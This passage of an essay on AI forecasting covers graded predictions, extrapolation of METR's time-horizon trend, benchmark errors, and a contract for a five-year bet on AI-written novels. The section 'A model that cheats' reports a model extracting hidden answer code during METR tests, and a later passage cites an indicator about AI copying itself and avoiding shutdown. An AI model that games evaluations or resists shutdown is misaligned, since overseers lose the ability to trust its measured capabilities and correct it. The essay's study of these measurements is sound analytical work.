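By August 2026 the estimated pace had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), and Kokotajlo uses 75%. But the team had also removed old predictions, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, where progress on SWE-bench Verified had been slow. Dropping forecasts whose dates have passed makes sense for estimating the current pace, but the two estimates now cover different sets of predictions, so some of the increase may come from that change.

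The team's biggest error in that update was about public attention. A survey showed no increase in how important people consider AI, and the team wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure, because AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier. The team may be right, but forecasters are more likely to question a measure when the result goes against them, and nobody on the team suggested replacing the revenue figures.

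The update also changes the team's future forecasts, which will assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slows AI down, a missed date will no longer show that the forecast was wrong.

### Predictions that something won't happen yet

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, has kept one of the longest public records of graded forecasts. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he writes that they have held up well, although he was a little too optimistic overall. He has never changed the original wording or dates, and he puts later comments in a separate column, so readers can check his verdicts.

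Most of his predictions have the form "no earlier than" a certain year. For example, he predicted in 2018 that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. People called him a pessimist, but their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. The prediction was useful because it contradicted what many people expected.

But a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event comes too soon. Only one of Brooks's 18 predictions about cars also gives a year by which the event should happen. He predicted a permanent human colony on Mars no earlier than 2036, and now doubts that one will exist before 2050. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he calls his Mars dates wildly optimistic, yet expects to mark them as "not wrong". Someone who predicted "no earlier than 2036" for every difficult technology would probably build up a good record too.

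#### What counts as driverless

Brooks has a category called "hemming and hawing" for technologies that seem to have arrived but aren't what their makers promised. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo's taxis have no driver, and a passenger in San Francisco might reasonably think such a service already exists. Brooks doesn't consider the cars truly driverless, because remote staff can tell a car to ignore a broken traffic light, and gig workers come to close doors that passengers leave open.

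His distinction isn't arbitrary, because companies did promise cars that needed no human help. But he decides for himself how much help is too much. He handled another prediction better. He had said driverless taxis would not operate in 50 large US cities before 2028, and in 2026 he agreed to count services like Waymo's. Waymo operated in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so he expects to be right even under the definition that favors his critics.

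Loose wording can also make a lucky guess look like a success. Brooks predicted that people would agree on the "next big thing" in AI between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as confirming this, though he admits he had no idea what that thing would be. He was right about the timing, but almost any major advance in those five years would have qualified.

His record also leaves out the predictions he decided not to make. In 2018 he nearly predicted when Bitcoin, then worth over $12,000, would fall to $200, but dropped the idea because he knew little about the subject. That was sensible, but it means his record shows how well he forecasts in his own field and doesn't show that he would do as well elsewhere.

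### Grading your own forecasts

The best-known generous self-assessment is Ray Kurzweil's. In 2010 he reviewed the 147 predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and judged 86% of them correct or "essentially correct", which allowed for an error of a year or two. When the researcher Stuart Armstrong later asked volunteers to grade the book's predictions for 2009, they judged only about 42% true or weakly true. The volunteers divided up the predictions differently, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points.

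Forecasters who grade themselves don't always do so in their own favor. Cotra's verdict on the mathematics paper is generous to AI and makes her Brier score worse, and the AI Futures Project gave itself a low mark on research speed that no outsider could have forced it to give. But both graders have views about how fast AI is moving, and a forecaster can care more about being right on that than about a score. Cotra's verdict suggests that AI is ahead of schedule, and the AI Futures Project's that it is behind.

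Partial credit gives a grader more discretion. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions for the following year, has graded 69 of its own forecasts and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a 48% success rate, or 57% if partial hits earn half a point. Neither figure shows how good the forecasts were, because the report gives no probabilities. A 48% success rate would be excellent if most people had given the events a 10% chance, but poor if everyone had expected them.

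Having someone else do the grading helps, but that person must also decide which sentences are predictions. The person who graded Kokotajlo's essay tried using an AI model to find them, and it found two that the grader had missed. It also invented dates and graded a prediction for 2030, which was still in the future.

A grader can at least commit to a standard before the remaining evidence arrives. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from a 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as open or too early to grade, and states what evidence would reverse each verdict. Before December 31, Cotra could do the same for the birthday party, for example by saying one documented party would be enough if an agent organized all of it for no more than a planner's fee.

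## Extrapolating measured trends when the tests keep changing

After losing his bet on the seven milestones, Barnett wrote that he could have avoided the mistake by extending existing trends. To forecast this way, researchers measure a series of AI systems over several years, draw a line through the results and extend it to the date they care about. This takes less personal judgment than predicting when an AI will organize a wedding, but a five-year forecast depends heavily on which past years the researchers use. Someone must also be able to repeat the measurement when the forecast comes due.

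### From human working time to a doubling time

METR's curve is the best-known example. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours.

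The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. They then gave AI models about eight attempts at each task, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often at longer tasks, so the researchers fitted a falling curve to each model's results:

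p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length in human working time, and β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so METR calls *h* the model's 50% time horizon. This time horizon is unrelated to a forecast's horizon.

If a model has a 50% time horizon of one hour and β is 0.86, the curve gives it an 80% chance of completing a 12-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a five-hour task. This fivefold gap between the 80% and 50% horizons is fairly typical, since the models' 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% ones.

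The name "time horizon" causes confusion. In a METR (2026) note, one of the measure's main creators explains that it isn't the length of time an AI can work independently, and that an AI doesn't have even odds of succeeding at every task of that length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

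The last step is to plot each leading model's time horizon against its release date. GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, which means exponential growth, with a doubling about every 207 days. If *h₀* is today's time horizon and *D* is the doubling time in days, the forecast for *T* days ahead is

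h₀ × 2^(T/D)

Kwa and colleagues used this trend to estimate when models would reach a time horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They added that the interval did not account for most of their uncertainty, which was about whether the trend would change and whether it applied to real work.

### Nine doublings or twenty

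An error in the doubling time changes a forecast much more than an error in the starting point. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 model has a time horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a month. At 218 days per doubling, models would reach a one-month horizon in 4.8 years. They would reach it 0.6 years later if o1's true time horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

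In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its measurements and enlarged the set of tasks to 228. It reported three doubling times, each covering a period that starts in a different year. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes and projects it five years ahead at each doubling time, counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Doublings in five years | Forecast time horizon |
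|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 9.3 | 1.7 working years |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 14.0 | 43 working years |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 20.6 | 4,300 working years |

The highest forecast, 4,300 years, is about 2,500 times the lowest, and it is hard to interpret. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could divide them among themselves. A 4,300-year task would therefore have to be a single project whose parts all depended on each other.

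The choice of years matters much less for nearer targets. Opus 4.5 was about five doublings short of a one-month time horizon, which would take 1.2 years at the fastest rate and 2.7 years at the slowest. Two people using those two rates would be only 18 months apart on when models reach one month, but very far apart on the time horizon in five years.

### Which years to use

The trend line that starts in 2019 includes the most models, so one unusual release can't move it much. But its earliest points come from models that could do only tasks lasting a few seconds. METR didn't retest the models from before 2023 on the revised tasks but carried over their old results.

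The argument for starting the trend in 2024 is that companies have changed how they train models. Kwa and colleagues suggest that growth may have sped up because companies began training models to carry out long sequences of actions. They also warn that this could be a one-time gain, after which growth would slow. Their trend for 2024 and 2025 relied on only seven leading models.

Changing the tasks can also change the trend. When METR revised its tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although many of the models were the same. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Over five years, the shorter doubling time alone would make the forecast about 14 times higher.

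Errors in the human times can have a similar effect. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for 2024 models. They suspected errors in the benchmark's time estimates. Four problems labeled as taking under 15 minutes took METR's testers 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. If the easy tasks take longer than their labels, the early models that could do only those tasks were better than they looked, and progress since then has been slower than the 70-day doubling time.

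A forecaster can compare periods by pretending it is still an earlier date. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, does this by fitting a trend only to models released before a chosen date and checking it against later ones. We can do a rough version of this with METR's January figures. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours.

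Astra came out a little over nine months after Opus 4.5. Extrapolating over that time gives about 14 hours using the doubling time since 2019, 24 hours using the one since 2023, and 49 hours using the one since 2024. The last is closest to the reported "about a working week", but that phrase is a journalist's summary, METR had changed the tasks again, and nine months is a short test. Faisal gives the new doubling time as 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is longer than METR's January figure for models since 2024.

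Progress could also outpace these trends if AI does more of the research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi reports that METR investigated Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted some of the key findings. Kwa and colleagues, however, expect limits on computing power to slow growth somewhat.

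The recent rate is the easiest to defend for a one-year forecast. Using it for five years assumes that a pace seen for about two years will continue for more than twice as long, while using the rate since 2019 assumes that progress will soon slow sharply. A forecaster who can't rule out either should give some probability to both, even though the resulting range will be very wide.

### When the tasks are too short

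A trend forecast may also be impossible to check. None of METR's 228 tasks takes more than 30 hours. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. In a February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) called the set nearly saturated, meaning the best models could already do almost all of it. By May, METR was warning on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

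Opus 4.5 was only 1.6 doublings below that limit. Even at the slowest of the three rates, models would pass it in less than a year. Anyone who made a five-year bet on these tasks in January 2026 would have had no reliable way to settle it for most of that time.

Small decisions have large effects near the limit of what the tests can measure. In March METR (2026) lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% after correcting a modelling mistake that had inflated them. The corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but it fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes when METR left out publicly available tasks. METR also tried counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. This should only have made the model look better, but its time horizon fell to nine hours. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task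 length. A bet on whether Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of at least ten hours could have gone either way, depending on these choices.

Longer tasks would help, but timing people for weeks is expensive, so researchers have to estimate more of the task lengths. METR calculated that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four (two doublings) of the true length.

A doubling of the time horizon may also mean something different on longer tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that difficulty will rise steadily beyond 30 hours. If it levels off again, a modest improvement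 in the models could raise the time horizon from a week to several months. If it rises steeply, growth in the time horizon could stall while the models keep improving.

#### A model that cheats

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

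| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Suppose two people had bet on whether Sol's time horizon would exceed 24 hours. The bet would resolve No if it specified METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, but they could dispute the result if it mentioned only "METR's time horizon." The loser could also point out that METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

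A bet on the longest time horizon of any model has another problem. METR doesn't promise to test every model, so the best one could be unmeasured on the day the bet is due. One version of METR's website listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models it hadn't measured.

### One model with two scores

A model's test score can depend heavily on its harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments. The model scored 99.9% with a harness called the Provider Adapter, which rival developers can't use, and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral Standard harness.

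A bet that an AI would score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026 would be won with one harness but still open with the other. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure, so a resolver who relied on the developer would probably answer Yes.

Either score could be the right one, depending on the question. Someone who wants to know what the best available system can do should let the developer choose the harness. But if the earlier points on a trend line came from the Standard harness, the next one should too. Otherwise, gains from better software around the model will look like gains in the model itself.

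The effect is often smaller. METR switched to new testing software in its January revision and ran five models on the same tasks with both the old and new software. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Differences of that size would matter only for a bet with a close result.

### Mistakes in the benchmark

OpenAI audited two software benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and found faulty items in both. If 10% of a benchmark's tests reject correct solutions, a perfect programmer would score 90%, so programming skill alone could not win a bet on reaching 95%. A model might still win it by memorizing the particular solutions that the tests accept.

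Such faults also make it harder to learn from a resolved forecast. The forecasters who expected too high a score on SWE-bench Verified for 2025 may have overestimated AI or the highest score the benchmark allowed. Faulty tests can also accept wrong answers, as Barnett found with APPS.

Naming a backup benchmark is sensible, but it wouldn't have been enough here. Two people who had bet on SWE-bench Verified, with SWE-bench Pro as the backup, would still have had to find a third test or agree on which items to remove.

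Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, the benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on version 2 of the benchmark's hardest tier. Someone who had bet on a score of 95% before the correction would want to count this result, but the other side could say they had agreed to a different set of problems. If the original answer key had errors, an AI that solved every problem correctly would have lost points. The corrected version is closer to what both sides presumably wanted to know, but a resolver can't assume they would accept it. Scores from the two versions shouldn't appear on the same trend line unless somebody has tested the same models on both.

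### Clean tasks and messy work

Even an error-free benchmark leaves out much of what makes real work difficult. METR's original tasks come with clear instructions and a program that marks the answer. None requires the AI to deal with people or other AI agents, and few penalize a single mistake.

Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" features, such as whether mistakes are irreversible and whether the situation changes while the AI is working. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than eight. They thought writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Each additional feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points, compared with what the task's length would predict.

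METR also tested three models on a handful of real problems from its own code. One was to write simple comments in ten files. A maintainer of the code took less than five minutes, an outside contractor took 93 minutes, and the models failed in all of their roughly 30 attempts. On the problems that both groups tried, contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as maintainers.

METR bases its task lengths on people who, like the contractors, are new to the work. If those few problems are typical, a two-hour time horizon corresponds to only 7 to 24 minutes of work by someone who knows the project.

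METR's November 2026 update extended the trend to a working week, but models failed at some of the tasks that require more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, which is part of METR's own everyday work, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

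#### A delay or a different ability

One view is that messy work is improving along the same kind of curve but is further behind. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on METR's tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points for both the messier and the cleaner tasks. If work has a time horizon *k* times shorter than METR's, it is log₂(*k*) doublings behind. At 131 days per doubling, work with a time horizon ten times shorter would be about 1.2 years behind, and work with one a thousand times shorter would be 3.6 years behind. At 196.5 days per doubling, a time horizon a thousand times shorter would mean a delay of 5.4 years.

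METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Someone who believes that every gap will eventually close can therefore still bet against AI managing a particular messy task within five years.

The other view is that models improve quickly at checkable tasks because those tasks can be checked. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. A computer can score a program or a mathematical answer immediately, but finding out whether a research direction was a good choice may take years. If most recent progress comes from this kind of training, there is no reason to expect models' judgment to improve at the same rate, and the gap between judgment and checkable skills could grow.

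Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between AI's performance on tests and on real work is growing. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The length of real tasks that AI could do at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's trend would suggest.

These figures come from actual work, which makes them more relevant to most jobs than a benchmark. But employees choose what to give an AI, and they may choose harder problems as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam also uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published the same detail. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic suggests that AI is speeding up at least some real research, though much of that research is writing code that a computer can check.

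The ratio between the two time horizons should stay roughly constant if AI's ability to do messy work is only delayed, and grow if messy work requires a different ability. The evidence for a constant ratio comes from tasks that were only slightly messy, while the evidence for a growing one covers a few months of selected work. I would give the second more weight for tasks that need months of judgment, but neither is strong enough to settle a five-year disagreement.

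For some tasks, human working time may be the wrong measure. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies of video understanding and of a broad range of workplace tasks in which it poorly predicted whether AI would succeed. Novels could be similar. If a novelist spends 2,000 hours on a book, the 131-day trend reaches tasks of that length around the end of 2028. But a model can already produce 100,000 words far faster than a person, and the dispute is about whether people would want to read them.

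## Writing a five-year question that can be settled fairly

Readers can answer whether people want to read novels written by AI, provided that two bettors agree beforehand how to ask them. Suppose Ana still expects AI to write good novels and Ben still doubts it. In January 2027 they bet at even odds on whether, by the end of 2031, an AI system will write novels that readers choose as often as recently published human ones.

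The table gives the whole contract. The numbers are illustrative, but most of the clauses are there because something went wrong in an earlier bet or market.

| Clause | Terms | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The test measures which novels ordinary readers prefer. Both sides agree that it doesn't measure originality or what critics would think. | Arguing afterwards about what the result means |
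| System | Any AI system that its developer lets the testers use, public or not. The testers freeze the model, software and settings by December 31, 2031. | Tuning after the deadline |
| Human help | One set of instructions of up to 500 words for all the novels, plus a genre and a length for each. Nobody reads or edits drafts. | Crediting the AI with an editor's work |
| Budget | Up to $1,000 of computing per novel. Ana and Ben each pay half the cost of the final test into a fund at the start. | Unlimited spending, or no money for a test |
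| Attempts | The system submits 100 novels. It can write many drafts of each but has to choose one itself. | Picking the best draft by hand |
| Human books | The testers draw 100 novels at random from those that an agreed list of publishers releases in the three months after the freeze. The authors declare that they wrote the text without AI. | Choosing weak or famous opponents |
| Readers | 600 adults who finished at least six novels in the past year. Each reads one AI novel and one human novel of the same genre and similar length. | Choosing a panel for its taste |
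| Blinding | Both novels have the same format and no author's name, and come in random order. Readers say only which they preferred. | Prejudice for or against AI |
| Leaked or memorized text | An AI novel that copies over 50 consecutive words from an existing book loses all its comparisons. The testers replace any reader who recognizes a book. | Rewarding memory |
| Pass mark | Ana wins if readers choose the AI novel at least 270 times out of 600. | Arguing about "as often as" |
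| Replacements | The testers recruit reserve readers in the same way. Three named arbiters each have a named substitute. | Deadlock after a death or resignation |
| Early settlement | Either side can concede. Ana can also pay for one early test, in which the AI needs 300 choices out of 600. | Waiting years for an obvious result |
| Fallback | If the test becomes impossible and neither side is to blame, the arbiters estimate the chance that the best system would have passed, and divide the stakes in that proportion. | A bet with no result |
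| No test | If the test is possible but nobody has completed it by December 31, 2032, Ana loses, unless Ben obstructed it. | Stalling |

### The clauses that cost the most

Readers' choices are only a stand-in for good writing. Gil accepts a stand-in if it gives substantial information about what the bettors care about. Ana and Ben don't have to agree that this one is perfect, but they should write down which of their beliefs a pass would change. Ben might accept that a pass would show ordinary readers no longer need human novelists, but still deny that an AI could write a book worth studying.

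Choosing the human books is difficult. Old novels were written without AI help, but the system has probably trained on them and readers may know them. New novels avoid both problems, but by 2031 many authors may be using AI, and the testers can't easily check an author's claim not to have used it. A suspicious reader could also search for a sentence online and discover which novel is on sale. Giving readers printed copies with changed titles would discourage this but not prevent it.

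Some readers won't finish both novels. If the testers dropped them from the count, a novel that bored half its readers would be judged only by the other half. The testers should therefore count a reader who abandons one novel as choosing the other, and replace a reader who abandons both.

The test would also be expensive. Two novels of 80,000 words take nearly 11 hours to read at 250 words a minute, so 600 readers would need about 6,400 hours. Paying them $20 an hour would cost $128,000, and the computing could add $100,000. Few private bettors would pay that to settle a bet, so Ana and Ben would probably need sponsors. Using 5,000-word stories instead would cut the readers' pay to about $8,000, but the bet would no longer be about novels.

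The limit on computing spending affects what a failure shows. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra sets the limit at the price of hiring a person, which would be $50,000 for a novelist who spends 2,000 hours on a book at $25 an hour. A system that fails with $1,000 might have passed with $50,000, so Ben would have shown only that AI can't yet do this for $1,000.

The bet also has to specify who loses if nobody runs the test. Ana is the better choice because she made the claim, but this is fair only if the money is already in the fund. She should account for the remaining risk that the test isn't run when she sets her odds.

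### Why the pass mark is 45%

Even if readers had no preference, they would choose the AI in fewer than half of 400 comparisons almost half the time. A pass mark of 50% would therefore often fail a system that had matched human novelists. Ana and Ben use 45% instead, and agree that a system readers choose only 40% of the time falls short.

Suppose the test consisted of 400 independent choices, and readers in general would choose the AI novel with probability *p*. The AI would get 400*p* choices on average, with a standard deviation of √(400*p*(1 − *p*)). At *p* = 50%, that is 200 choices with a standard deviation of 10, so the pass mark of 180 is two standard deviations below the average.

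| How often readers in general would choose the AI novel | Chance that the AI gets at least 180 of 400 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 47% | 80% |
| 45% | 52% |
| 43% | 22% |
| 40% | 2% |

A system at 45% has about an even chance of passing, and moving the pass mark would only give a different system those odds. A larger test would narrow the range of doubtful cases. With 1,600 independent choices and a pass mark of 47.5%, the bettors could distinguish 50% from 45% as reliably as this test distinguishes 50% from 40%.

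The early test needs a higher mark because every extra test gives a mediocre system another chance to pass by luck. If the mark were 45% on both tests, a system at exactly that level would have about a 77% chance of passing at least one. If the early test's mark were 50%, that system would pass it only about 2% of the time.

#### Why 600 choices count as 400

The choices would be independent only if every reader judged a different pair of books. When several readers judge the same pair, their choices tend to agree. One of the AI's novels might be unusually good, or its human competitor unusually dull, and every reader of that pair would be affected. The usual correction is

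effective number of choices = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the total number of choices, *m* is the number of readers per pair, and ρ is the correlation between two readers' choices about the same pair. If ρ is 0.1, readers would choose the AI novel between about 34% and 66% of the time in roughly two-thirds of the pairs, even if the overall figure was 50%.

| Pairs of novels | Readers per pair | Choices needed to equal 400 independent ones |
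|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 |
| 100 | 6 | 600 |
| 50 | 36 | 1,800 |
| 40 or fewer | any number | impossible |

Extra readers can't make up for too few books. With 20 pairs, even a million readers would provide no more information than 200 independent choices, because adding readers only makes the measurements of those same 20 pairs more precise.

Reusing readers causes the same problem. Someone who dislikes first-person narrators will apply that dislike to every pair she reads, so under the contract each reader sees only one pair.

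The value of 0.1 for ρ is a guess, and Ana and Ben should check it with a small trial before they settle on the numbers. If ρ were 0.2, the 600 choices would provide only as much information as 300 independent ones, and the chance of a wrong result for a system at 50% or 40% would rise from about 2% to about 4%.

### What published guidance would change

Metaculus advises question writers to leave little room for discretion and to avoid changing a question after forecasting opens. The contract mostly follows this advice. It would also stay within the platform's limit on staff time, because the testers would do all the reading and the staff would only look up one published count.

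In a separate checklist, Metaculus warns against headlines that claim more than the criteria do, as "AI writes as well as humans" would for this bet. Metaculus also asks whether the writer wants to forecast the true answer or what a particular source will report, and it assumes the true answer unless the writer specifies otherwise. Ana and Ben should specify that they are betting on the reported result. The arbiters can correct a counting error, but an argument that the readers had poor taste, however good, shouldn't change who gets paid.

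Long Bets, the site that hosts the bet between Kapor and Kurzweil, requires bets to run for at least two years and to be about something that matters to society or science. Each side also has to publish an argument for why it expects to be right, so when the bet ends, people can compare the arguments with what happened. Kevin Kelly, who co-founded the site, writes in *The Million Dollar Long Bet* that recording the reasoning is meant to sharpen the logic of forecasts.

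Ana and Ben should adopt this rule. Suppose Ana argues that AI will learn to plan complicated plots, but readers choose its novels for their jokes, despite the confused plots. She should then win the money but lose some credit for her theory.

Long Bets also reviews the terms and resolves disagreements. In *Long Term Bets*, jefftk explains that the winner's charity gets the original stakes and half the investment returns, while the foundation keeps the other half. He compares this to a 41% fee on a 30-year bet. On the same assumptions, the fee for a five-year bet would be about 13%. That could be a reasonable price for a resolver both sides trust, but it would fall far short of paying for 600 readers.

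#### When evaluators have to agree

In some recent forecasts, an AI succeeds at a fuzzy task if the people evaluating its work agree that it has. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, gave a 40% chance that by the end of 2026 an AI could watch videos of chess games and reliably detect when a player breaks the rule that a touched piece must be moved. The forecast comes true if evaluators agree, or there is a broad public consensus, that the AI is about as reliable as a careful person who knows the rules.

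The forecast also specifies that the AI should miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and give a reasonable justification in more than 90% of ambiguous cases. Other people must have had ample opportunity to search for videos that fool the system before anyone decides whether the forecast came true. This last condition would be useful in many AI bets, since a developer's own examples rarely show where a system fails.

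For a harder task, Ren and Khoja rely on one judge, the mathematician Daniel Litt. They gave an 85% chance that by the end of 2029 an AI would write a number theory paper that Litt judged good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*. The AI must work without detailed guidance, on a computing budget of $100,000 per paper. Using one judge is much cheaper than recruiting a panel, but Ren and Khoja name no substitute in case Litt is unavailable.

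Neither method would work for Ana and Ben. Chess experts can agree on whether a player touched a bishop, and mathematicians largely agree on whether a proof is good, but the general readers in the literary experiment described earlier agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict. If Ana had to get readers to agree that an AI novel was as good as a human one, she would probably lose even if a person had written the "AI" novel. Counting readers' choices avoids this problem, because the AI can pass even if readers disagree about every book.

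### Learning something before 2031

Ana and Ben can split the claim into smaller tests that come due each year, using the same rules for freezing the system and blinding the readers.

| End of | What readers compare | What the AI has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Stories of 5,000 words | Write appealing prose and develop one idea |
| 2028 | Stories of 20,000 words | Manage a plot with several characters |
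| 2029 | The first 40,000 words of novels | Keep readers interested for hours |
| 2030 | A small sample of complete novels | Everything in the final test |

The yearly results don't decide the bet. Their purpose is to show whether the bettors change their minds when the evidence arrives, so both should write down their planned changes in advance. If *U* is the final event and *C* is a yearly indicator, each person's forecasts have to satisfy

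P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C happens) + P(not C) × P(U if C doesn't happen)

Suppose Ana thinks the final event has an 80% chance of happening and the 2027 stories have an 80% chance of passing. If a pass would raise her estimate for the final event to 88%, a failure must lower it to 48%. It is inconsistent to say that a pass would make you more confident but a failure wouldn't matter.

The equation also shows that a good indicator has to be relevant and have an uncertain result. If Ana were 99% sure that the stories would pass, a pass could raise her forecast by at most 0.8 points.

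#### Finding informative indicators

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to find such indicators for a much larger question, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees usually named a series of events, at dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, that would make them more worried. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, though its probability could depend on an earlier event in the series.

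The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. For each one, they considered several wordings and looked for cases where the answer would be misleading. They also adjusted thresholds that made the answer too predictable.

Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their forecast of extinction. Each question's score was the share of their uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove, on average. Questions due by 2030 were about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. One of the popular questions, about the bet between Kapor and Kurzweil, scored 0.27%. The comparison favors the new questions, since nobody had chosen the popular ones to inform forecasts of extinction.

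Even the best new question scored only 6.34%. It asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and draw an ineffective response. These figures describe how much people expected to change their minds, which they often estimated after less than a minute's thought. Nobody will know whether they do change their minds until the questions start to resolve in 2030.

#### Eight weeks of discussion

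*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a related project from the same institute that tried to find indicators that would bring two opposing groups closer to agreement. The researchers recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. In April and May 2023, the participants read background material, debated online, and met in pairs to summarize each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

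| Group | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% |

Even this small movement overstates the effect of the discussion. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. Among the sceptics, roughly as many lowered their forecasts as raised them.

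The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for indicators. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In a typical pair with opposing views, the two forecasts were 22.7 percentage points apart. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap to 21.5 points on average, a reduction of about 5%.

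The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* offers a reason for this. If two people knew of a single question whose answer would probably bring their views closer, they would already disagree less. Much of the disagreement between the study's worried and sceptical participants was also about what would happen long after 2030. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

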